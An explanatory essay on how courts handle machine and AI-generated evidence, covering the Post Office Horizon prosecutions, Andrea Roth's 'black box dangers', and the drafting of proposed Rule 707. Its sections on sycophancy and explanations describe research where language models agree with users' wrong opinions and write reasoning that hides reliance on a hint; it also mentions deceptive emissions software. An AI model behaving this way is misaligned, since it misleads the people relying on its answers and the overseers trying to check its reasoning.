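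In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people without specialist training judged whether evidence photographs were real or AI-generated. Spotting a fake is a different skill from judging whether an honest system has made a mistake. A project at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, is closer to the second skill. Its researchers plan to compare verdicts based on facial recognition with verdicts based on an eyewitness or physical evidence. This would show which kind of evidence jurors find more convincing, but not whether they believe correct matches more than incorrect ones.

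No published experiment appears to have asked mock jurors to assess an AI that testifies, is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and is cross-examined. For now, evidence on whether fact-finders can tell accurate AI testimony from inaccurate testimony has to come from simpler tasks and from real cases in which the truth emerged later.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

The best-known real cases involved ordinary accounting software. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed contractors called sub-postmasters run many of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, but some of the shortfalls existed only in the software.

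The Post Office investigated its own sub-postmasters. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. The charges were usually theft, fraud or false accounting.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of the sub-postmasters who contested the charges before a jury. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. At her 2010 trial, her computer expert suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong, while a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The prosecution argued that a system used in so many branches had to be fairly robust. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

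Widespread use of a computer system does not show that it is reliable in the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one year 14 of 14,000 sub-postmasters steal from their branches, and the software creates a false shortfall in 14 other branches. The software is then right about 99.9% of branches, but a jury sees only the 28 branches with shortfalls, and half of those shortfalls are false.

Judges without juries could make the same mistake. In 2007, the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, to repay about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and the judge concluded that the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and went bankrupt.

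Other fact-finders rejected the computer evidence. A jury acquitted Suzanne Palmer, who ran a branch in Essex, in the same month that Castleton lost. The jurors asked what she was supposed to have done if she disagreed with Horizon's figures, and the Post Office's witness could not answer. They could see, without needing to understand the software, that a sub-postmaster had no good way to dispute its figures.

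Horizon is weaker evidence of how jurors think than the number of convictions suggests. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed their testimony against the computer records. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence that one of them, Jo Hamilton, stole anything, but she admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Such pleas show that defendants thought they had little chance against the computer evidence.

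Juries that did hear a contested case often lacked the most important facts. Days before Misra's trial, a Post Office lawyer received a report of a fault in a newer version of Horizon that could produce false balances, and nobody told Misra's defense. The jury might have convicted her anyway, but it had no fair chance to tell a sound system from a faulty one.

Each court also saw only one sub-postmaster, and the Post Office told many of those who complained that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. A single unexplained shortfall suggests a dishonest or careless person. Hundreds of shortfalls after the arrival of a new computer system suggest a problem with the system, but only someone who could compare the cases could see that pattern.

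Journalists and the sub-postmasters themselves brought the pattern to light. In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster in Wales, helped found a campaign group. Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

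The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's and Hamilton's. In 2024, after a television drama brought the scandal to a much larger audience, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. The Scottish Parliament passed its own law. These laws came almost 14 years after Misra's trial and about 25 years after the first branches received Horizon.

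### England's presumption that computers work

English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. It thought the rule was burdensome and did little good, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from data entry mistakes.

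Parliament followed the advice, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly. If the defense produces real evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of Horizon's faults, and defense lawyers struggled to get them.

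Many of Horizon's errors were of a kind the Law Commission had thought rare. Sub-postmasters could see that the totals were wrong but not why, and the accounts could show money missing even when nobody had mistyped anything.

The old rule might not have protected the sub-postmasters. Under section 69, the Post Office could have offered a certificate or a witness to say that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu's engineer gave the jury much the same assurance in Misra's case. Regardless of the presumption, the Post Office also had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defense, and the Court of Appeal found that it had failed to do so. A rule that required test results and a list of known errors would have been harder to satisfy with a general assurance.

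The government has considered changing the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked lawyers, computer scientists and others for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

One difficulty with reform is deciding which evidence it should cover. Nearly all modern evidence passes through a computer, and prosecutors would spend most of their time proving reliability if they had to do it for every phone that stored a text message. The Ministry proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates and to leave out material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. The first group would include the shortfalls that Horizon reported and the conclusions of an AI system. But many phones now use AI to sharpen and alter photographs as they take them,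 so the two groups may be hard to separate.

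## What can be wrong with a machine's answer and what would show it

The Ministry of Justice's proposed distinction between what software generates and what a device merely records resembles one that Andrea Roth drew in the 2017 law review article *Machine Testimony*. Roth starts from the fact that jurors can examine a bloodstained knife for themselves, whereas the reliability of a claim depends on its source.

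One of Roth's examples is the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border officers arrested in 2003. He said he was still in Mexico at the time. An officer had taken a GPS reading at the scene and entered the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a digital tack on the American side of the border. The appeals court agreed that the tack made an assertion, but treated it much like physical evidence because a program had placed it. Roth objects that this leaves the tack's accuracy largely unexamined. Jurors could not tell by looking at the tack whether it was in the right place.

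Some machines don't raise this problem. An email program that delivers a witness's message adds no claim of its own, so only the witness's credibility matters. PROBabLE Futures (2025), in its response to the Ministry, distinguished the direct output of a computer process from recordings of human action. But some systems both relay what a person said and produce output of their own. Automatic transcription, for example, passes on a person's words but can get them wrong when the speaker has a heavy accent.

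Some courts and defendants have argued that the real source of a machine's claim is the person who programmed it. Roth replies that the programmer did not observe the event. A federal appeals court similarly reasoned that the technicians who ran a machine to test a blood sample for drugs knew what was in the blood only from the machine's data.

### Three faults behind a normal reading

Roth proposes three machine counterparts to the traditional weaknesses of human testimony. She calls them "black box dangers": falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error.

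Roth's example of falsehood by design is Volkswagen, whose engineers installed covert software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions during pollution tests. The reading itself would have looked ordinary, so somebody had to read the code or measure the emissions outside the official test to find the deception. A machine can also arrive at a deceptive strategy that nobody programmed. In one experiment, robots searching for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to it. Roth worries most about software built for litigation, because its developers may know which result their customers want.

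A machine is inarticulate when its output leads people to the wrong conclusion although its analysis may be sound. Roth compares this to an eyewitness who says "damn sure" and means 80% sure, while jurors take it to mean 99%. Jurors face the same difficulty when a diagnostic program reports that a disease was the "most likely" cause of death, so they need to know what probability the developers attached to those words. An operator can also cause the confusion by placing a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, where it correctly measures the cold air but misleads anyone who takes the reading for the temperature of the room. Wear is another cause, as when a weak battery makes an 8 on the display look like a 6.

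Analytical error means the machine gets the answer wrong. In the 1980s, a software design error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led it to give six people massive overdoses. Sound software can also receive bad input. If an officer tests a driver's breath too soon after the driver vomits, the machine can mistake alcohol left in the mouth for alcohol from the lungs. A system that learns from examples may pick up a false pattern. Roth imagines a system that learns from police classifications of 300 street encounters and infers that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal.

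Some analytical errors come from debatable choices. In the *Hillary* case, STRmix calculated that the defendant was 300,000 times as likely as a random person to have contributed to the DNA under the victim's fingernail. TrueAllele, another program, found no statistical support for a match. Developers of these programs must decide, for example, how likely a little contamination is, and STRmix's creator had chosen to call any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 inconclusive. Jurors cannot see these choices in the final number. Running the second program showed that the answer depended on the software, but not which answer was right.

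Even reading a machine's code may not show whether its answers are wrong. An expert who examined the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. But he could not say with reasonable certainty that they had produced a false reading. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not exclude the results, but it ordered changes to the software. Testing the machine on many samples of known alcohol concentration would have shown more directly how often it was wrong.

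### Invented facts and citations

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Courts have mostly encountered it as citations to cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 court decisions worldwide on such material, based on a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor.

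These numbers count only the inventions that somebody caught, so they do not measure how often models invent things. They would rise if more lawyers used AI or checked their opponents' citations more carefully. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a better measure, from 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Newer tools may do better.

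Most of the cases involve legal argument, but some involve evidence. One of Charlotin's entries, a Maryland case from January 2026, lists one fabricated and four misrepresented items under "exhibits or submissions". The Guardian reported on at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), they included AI-generated witness statements.

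A fake citation looks like a real one, but anyone with a legal database can expose it in minutes. An invented detail in an account of events is harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot summarizes a crash report and adds that the road was wet. That sentence would look just like the accurate ones around it, and jurors would learn of the mistake only if somebody compared the summary with the report.

### Answers that lean toward the questioner

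Language models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, a fault called sycophancy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly released models. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion attached, and with an incorrect one. Every model did best with the correct opinion and worst with the incorrect one.

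Presenting a wrong answer as a shared belief had the largest effect, cutting accuracy from 57% to 28%. That drop may exaggerate the problem, because the full wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", and a model could repeat X simply by taking the question literally. The next strongest wording, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and asked for the model's own view, still lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

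Commercial models have a similar weakness, at least on questions of judgment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. When the models changed their verdicts in replies addressed to the user, they mostly switched from blaming the person to excusing them.

A chatbot may agree with a prompt for reasons other than flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift toward a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believes it, and shift further when the prompt calls the source reliable. This is partly useful, because a model should respond to relevant information. But it also means an expert could tilt a chatbot's answer just by pasting in the client's version of events as background, without asking for a particular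 result.

Other users ask outright for the result they want, as 3M's expert did. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would get the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on the Guardian, reports that the Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

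An answer can be slanted without containing a false sentence. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes the risk that a model writing for one side will leave out legally relevant facts, and readers who have never seen those facts cannot tell that they are missing. Readers may even trust a sycophantic model more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people did so and rated such models as less biased. But the models were agreeing with those people, whereas jurors would be reading an answer that someone else had requested.

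The best evidence of slant is the prompt and any documents the user supplied. An opponent who has these can ask the question again without the prompt's suggestion, and then with the opposite suggestion. If the conclusion changes each time, it reflects the suggestion more than the facts.

### Different answers to the same question

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. They asked three leading models each question 20 times, using the setting that should make answers least random, to see which party the models thought should win. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

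A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from a model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in how much weight they gave the arguments. A fact-finder who saw only one answer would therefore have had no sign that another run might produce an answer for the other side.

These were close cases for human judges and the models date from 2024, so the percentages do not apply to easier questions or current systems. But newer models still contradict themselves at times. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, guarantees two things, and in another that it guarantees only one. Both answers scored 9 or more for quality.

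This instability would let a party repeat a question until it got a favorable answer. Suppose a chatbot supports the party's position in 30% of runs. If the party asks ten times, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one favorable answer. The party could then present only that answer, which would be genuine chatbot output.

An opponent could expose this by rerunning the question or obtaining a record of every attempt. But a consistent answer could still be wrong. Claude 3.5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o, yet the two agreed with the real courts about equally often, 53% and 54% of the time.

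### Explanations that leave out the real cause

Jurors may feel safer if the system explains its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the system reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like ordinary working, but researchers who traced its internal processing found that it had worked backward from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4.

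Models seldom mention such influences. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason step by step mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. A slanted answer can therefore come with a justification that looks sound. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that models often go along with a user's false premise and then produce plausible reasons for doing so.

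A better way to find the cause is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated a mistake Google's Gemma 3 made when explaining a short computer program. In 26 of 30 runs, the model misstated the range of numbers one function could produce. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not fit what it calculated. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

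Asking the model about itself may add little. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter their own answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model could after training on the same data, so neither seemed to have inside knowledge of its own reasons. Earlier research on this point is mixed. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. An experiment like the one on Gemma, by contrast, costs about $1 or $2 in computing fees, although it can miss some causes.

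A written explanation can still be useful as an argument. If jurors can check each step, it does not matter much how the model found the argument. The explanation is much weaker evidence that the prompt had no influence on the answer, or that the model considered everything it was given.

### Is a machine's memory like a recording?

Beale and Lawrence argue that machines have one great advantage over eyewitnesses. A robot's memory works much like a recording, while human memory is incomplete and open to suggestion. They therefore suggest that a machine's confidence could be a sign of its accuracy.

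The comparison works best for stored data. Sabine Gless's *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* describes imaginary testimony from a car after a collision. The testimony includes the car's location from stored navigation data, a report that its forward sensors detected the vehicle ahead slowing down, and a video from its recorder. A leading question cannot change records like these, and the other side can inspect them.

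But an accurate record of a machine's output can preserve a mistake. Beale and Lawrence themselves describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its system first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and finally as an unknown object. A log of those classifications would accurately show what the system computed, but it would be poor evidence of what was in the road. People can also alter stored data, as Fujitsu staff were able to do with the sub-postmasters' accounts.

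The comparison fails for text a language model generates. The model writes a new answer each time, and the wording of the question can change it. A wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of every model Seo and colleagues tested, so these systems have the weakness Beale and Lawrence hoped machines would avoid. On difficult questions, being given an opinion also made the models more confident, just as a police officer's confirmation can make an eyewitness more confident.

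Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence carries some information about whether its answer is right. But a court would need tests showing how often answers at a given confidence level are right, and whether that rate holds when the prompt contains one party's theory of the case.

Future systems may combine the two kinds of output, with a language model using a car's logs to answer questions. In Gless's example, the car's testimony is that the driver "ignored the warning". The logs could show that the warning sounded and the car then accelerated. Saying that the driver ignored the warning, rather than failed to hear it, is an inference, so jurors would need to see the log entries as well as the sentence.

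### An invented face search

Even an accurate error rate can mislead people who do not know how the system was used. In an invented example, police compare a picture of a robber with a database of 1,000,000 photographs. The software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. There is a 50% chance that the robber is in the database, and if he is, the software finds him 95% of the time.

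The police should expect about 10 false hits (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000). They should expect 0.475 correct hits on average (0.5 × 0.95). The chance that any given hit is the robber is therefore:

0.475 ÷ (10 + 0.475) ≈ 4.5%

The vendor could truthfully call this software 99.999% accurate, because it gives the right answer in 99,999 of every 100,000 comparisons between different people. But nearly all of those right answers concern people whom nobody suspects. Software that never reported a match would be useless, yet it would score even higher, because its only possible mistake in 1,000,000 comparisons would be missing the robber.

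A juror who hears "99.999% accurate" may conclude that there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the defendant is innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match (0.001% in the example) with the chance that a person who matches is innocent (about 95.5%). *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) reports that researchers identified the error as early as 1987 and that both prosecutors and defense lawyers still make it.

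The size of the search matters as much as the software. Throughout the table, the robber has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the software has a 95% chance of finding him if he is there.

| Invented search | Expected false hits | Chance that a given hit is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people, one false match per 100,000 comparisons | 10 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 people, same error rate | 0.01 | 98% |
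| 1,000,000 people, one false match per 10,000 comparisons | 100 | 0.5% |

The second search might cover everyone with a key to the building where the robbery happened. The third might use a blurred security camera image, on which the software makes more mistakes. In each case, the vendor could advertise the same result from its own tests on clear photographs.

A hit in the first search is still strong evidence. It is 95,000 times as likely for the robber as for an innocent person (0.95 ÷ 0.00001). But each person in the database starts with only a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of being the robber, and the hit raises this to about 1 in 22. Other evidence could raise it further. For example, phone records might place this man near the scene. If such records would always place the robber there, but would place only 1% of innocent people there, the chance that he is the robber would rise to about 83%.

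That calculation works only if the other evidence is independent of the man's face. An eyewitness who picks him from a lineup may be reacting to the same resemblance that the software found. The 4.5% is also the same for every hit, but a hit with an unusually high similarity score should carry more weight. Jurors therefore need to know both of the software's error rates, how many faces the police searched, how many hits there were and why the police chose this one.

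### What a validation study can establish

Error rates come from validation studies, in which researchers test a system on cases with known answers. A good result applies only to similar cases. Roth points out that studies often use ideal conditions, while laboratories turn to DNA software for the degraded and complicated samples that human analysts find hardest. In *Hillary*, the judge accepted that STRmix's developers had validated it, but the laboratory that supplied the DNA data had not done its own required studies.

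A measured error rate also depends on who was in the study. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises courts to look at error rates in the relevant populations. It warns that some programs for detecting AI-written text systematically misclassify the work of non-native speakers. An average error rate could hide this if the study included few such writers.

A small study can also make a system look better than it is. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a program with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. A 1% false match rate would produce 10,000 false hits in a search of 1,000,000 faces.

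Some outputs have no right answer to test against. Researchers can prepare a DNA mixture and check whether the program includes someone who did not contribute to it, but they cannot look up the true likelihood ratio, because it depends partly on assumptions about the sample. A program might therefore rarely include the wrong person and still, as Roth notes, report a ratio that is off by a factor of ten.

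Researchers can partly check the ratios by counting how many non-contributors receive high ones. If the ratios are sound, no more than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors should receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Checking a ratio of 300,000 this way would take far more comparisons. Roth also recommends stress tests of the software and independent review of its code and assumptions.

Language models are harder to validate because developers keep changing them and users can ask them almost anything. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme caution that they cannot guarantee others will be able to reproduce their results, since companies may alter the models. A study's error rate would be of much use in court only if the study used the same model version and settings as the expert, with similar questions and background material in the prompt.

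## Rules that keep unreliable AI output from the jury

Jurors will seldom know whether anyone has tested a system on cases like the one in front of them. A judge can demand the test results before trial and exclude the output if there are none. Some rules require the judge to demand more than others, and which rule applies to AI output currently depends on whether a human expert testifies about it.

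### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

American courts used to screen scientific evidence mainly by asking whether experts in the field generally accepted the method. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit the result of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Judges now had to assess the reliability of the method themselves. The Court suggested that they consider:

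- whether it is possible to test the method, and whether anyone has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, for example before publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant experts generally accept it

The list is a guide, and judges can leave out factors that don't fit. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience. Some states, including New York and Washington, still use *Frye*.

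These factors suit a facial-recognition program fairly well, because a laboratory can run it on thousands of pairs of photographs and count the mistakes. They suit a chatbot less well, partly because there is no recognized standard for how an expert should word a question about lost profits. The general acceptance factor could also mislead a judge into treating the public's heavy use of chatbots as evidence that forensic accountants accept them as a way to calculate damages. The prosecution made a similar mistake at Seema Misra's trial when it argued that Horizon must be robust because so many branches used it.

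Rule 702 also requires reliable application to the case, so a program that works well on passport photographs could fail the test if the police ran it on a blurred security camera still.

### The gap between authentic and reliable

When a proponent offers AI output without an expert, through an operator or a Rule 902(13) certificate, the opponent may have to rely on the authenticity rules. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the output is what the proponent claims it is.

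A proponent can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing a process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge applies the low standard to this showing, even though it concerns reliability. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a program is reliable enough for the case, but can see how a sensible juror might be convinced that it is. Rule 901 would allow the jury to hear the output, but the judge should exclude it under Rule 702, which requires the proponent to persuade the judge that the program is more likely than not reliable.

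The opponent can still object that the output is unreliable when there is a certificate under Rule 902(13), as the drafters of that rule noted. But the opponent needs a rule that excludes evidence for being unreliable. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably won't help. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules expects it not to apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In the Google Earth tack case, the appeals court said that worries about a malfunctioning machine belonged under the rules on authentication, where the standard is low.

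At the Committee's meeting in May 2026, Andrea Roth gave the example of software from the company Cellebrite, which police use to copy the contents of phones. The software can also analyze what it copies, for instance to work out who a suspect's key contacts are. Roth said that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the meeting that defenders were already seeing AI-generated evidence offered without an expert.

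Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, argued that judges don't need a new rule because Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence, already lets them require an expert. But Rule 611 does not oblige judges to require one or list what the expert must show, so two defendants facing the same kind of evidence could get very different protection.

### The rule published in August 2025

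Under the first version of proposed Rule 707, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". According to Eckert Seamans' *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, the Committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment.

If a police officer who is not an expert in facial-recognition software ran a search and showed the jury the match, the judge would first consider whether the match would count as expert opinion if a person had made it. A human examiner who compared the two faces with a specialized technique would normally have to qualify as an expert. The prosecution would therefore have to show that the program used sufficient data and a reliable method, and that the method worked reliably on these photographs.

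The Committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" covered too much, since even faxes and emails are machine-generated in the ordinary sense. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also called the rule overly broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. The exemption for simple instruments was another problem because it was unclear which instruments counted as simple. A thermometer does, but a breath tester with thousands of lines of code may not, and lawyers could spend days arguing about it.

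Others thought the rule premature. According to written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), the Committee's examples were unlikely to occur in practice, partly because a party would take a risk by offering technical AI evidence without an expert. The Justice Department agreed that the problem had not yet appeared in court.

A shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Parties don't have to label their evidence as AI, and an opponent who expects to lose under the low standard of Rule 901 has little reason to object. Without an objection, there is usually no written ruling. The public defenders' account of their own cases is better evidence, though they have an interest in stricter rules for prosecutors.

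**Dispensing with experts.** The Washington Legal Foundation said in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the proposed rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (NACA, 2026) was concerned that parties could introduce AI output with a technical declaration and no subject-matter expert to testify about it.

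This fear may be justified even though the draft added requirements to evidence that might otherwise face almost none, because a rule can also change what lawyers think is respectable. A company that would once have hired an accident-reconstruction expert might interpret the new rule as approval to submit the program's output with some paperwork instead. The company would save the expert's fee and avoid a hostile cross-examination.

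Some commenters wanted AI-specific requirements separate from Rule 702. The Committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, recommended against this because the same output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. A party could choose whichever was easier to meet.

### The May 2026 redraft

Capra brought the Committee three revised versions, which differed mainly in what they required of experts. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge could admit the output. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the opponent could cross-examine someone. The Committee preferred a compromise. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as the draft note's examples of convincing validation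 tests and objective studies with low error rates.

The redraft sets out Rule 702's requirements in full instead of referring to them. It adds three other provisions:

- The proponent must give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Courts already treat distances from Google Maps this way.
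- "Artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated", with a definition taken from a 2020 federal law.

Roth pointed out that "provide an expert" does not necessarily mean having one testify at trial. An expert could satisfy the judge with a sworn statement before trial, and the jury might then hear the output from the officer who ran the system. The redraft therefore does more to keep out bad evidence than to help jurors weigh the evidence that is admitted. The draft note acknowledges that output may be harder to attack than a human expert and suggests that judges consider warning jurors about it.

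The new definition, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, may also be both too broad and too narrow. It could include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. Yet it might not cover Horizon, because adding up transactions and reporting a shortfall is hardly making a prediction or a recommendation. The phrase "machine-generated" was clumsy, but it would have been more likely to cover the computer evidence behind the sub-postmasters' convictions.

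### What a judge would look at

The redraft's note lists factors a judge would usually consider. The table applies them to an invented case in which the police matched a suspect to a security camera image.

| What the judge would consider | In the facial-recognition case |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the relevant population | Did the photographs used in training include enough people of the suspect's age, sex and ethnicity? |
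| Whether anyone has validated the system under similar conditions | Did the tests use images as dark and blurred as this one? |
| What records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output | Can the police show which photographs they searched, and can the defense rerun the search? |
| Whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it | Has anyone but the vendor tested it, and does the license let outside researchers do so? |
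| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works | Has the defense received as much information as it would get about a human examiner? |

Whether a tool has been validated under conditions similar to those in the case can decide whether a judge admits its output. In the *Hillary* murder case, the judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory lacked validation studies. Hillary had chosen a trial without a jury, and the same judge later acquitted him.

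Access to AI systems is likely to cause more disputes, because developers often treat their code and training data as trade secrets and some licenses forbid outside testing. The draft would not force a company to open its system, but it would let the judge count secrecy against the party offering the output. That may push customers such as police departments to buy systems that outsiders can examine.

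The note is stricter when nobody can explain how a system works: in most such cases, the judge should find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. A modern system can be unexplainable because training sets its many internal numbers automatically, and no engineer chooses them one by one or knows what each contributes to an answer. This explanation is more accurate than the note's suggestion that the machine has "developed the ability to program itself".

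The note lets the proponent overcome this default with an expert who describes how the system was trained and with validation studies that show a low error rate. Without that exception, the default would keep out a great deal of evidence, including most current facial recognition. The exception would probably decide most cases. Its emphasis on validation is sensible, because an error rate measured under the right conditions is better evidence of accuracy than an account of how the system works. For example, reading the code of the Alcotest, a breath tester, did not settle whether it gave false results.

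If a case is unusual, the judge needs some explanation of what the system responds to before deciding whether tests on ordinary cases apply. A chatbot's own account of its reasoning should not count as that explanation, because such accounts often leave out what produced the answer.

### The October 2026 meeting

The Committee agreed in May that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but it chose not to start one. Instead, it unanimously decided to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practicing lawyers at its fall meeting. The committee that oversees it took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was now more than three years from taking effect.

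Lexvisio (2026) dated this "mini-conference" October 15, and the Committee was to meet in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group of corporations and defense lawyers, sent questions in advance. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the Committee to consider not only admissibility but also whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions about it. This was also the redraft's weak point, and LCJ raised it on behalf of companies that might want to use such evidence as well as oppose it.

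The meeting does not seem to have brought a rule closer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, online by early November, described the work as slowed by concerns about the burden on lawyers, the pace of rule-making and how to define AI, and reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The overseeing committee next meets on January 5, 2027. For now, a federal judge who wants to screen AI output offered without an expert must use the existing rules.

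### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish evidence that everyone knows came from AI from evidence that may be a disguised fake. Rule 707 would cover the first kind. A deepfake raises the question of whether an item is genuine, which is separate from whether its source is accurate. For example, a printout from a faulty face search is still an authentic printout. A fabricated video of a robbery is not authentic, because no camera recorded the robbery.

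The Committee has drafted a separate Rule 901(c) for fakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party succeeds, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who merely recognizes the people in a video would usually no longer be enough, since the witness would recognize them in a good fake too.

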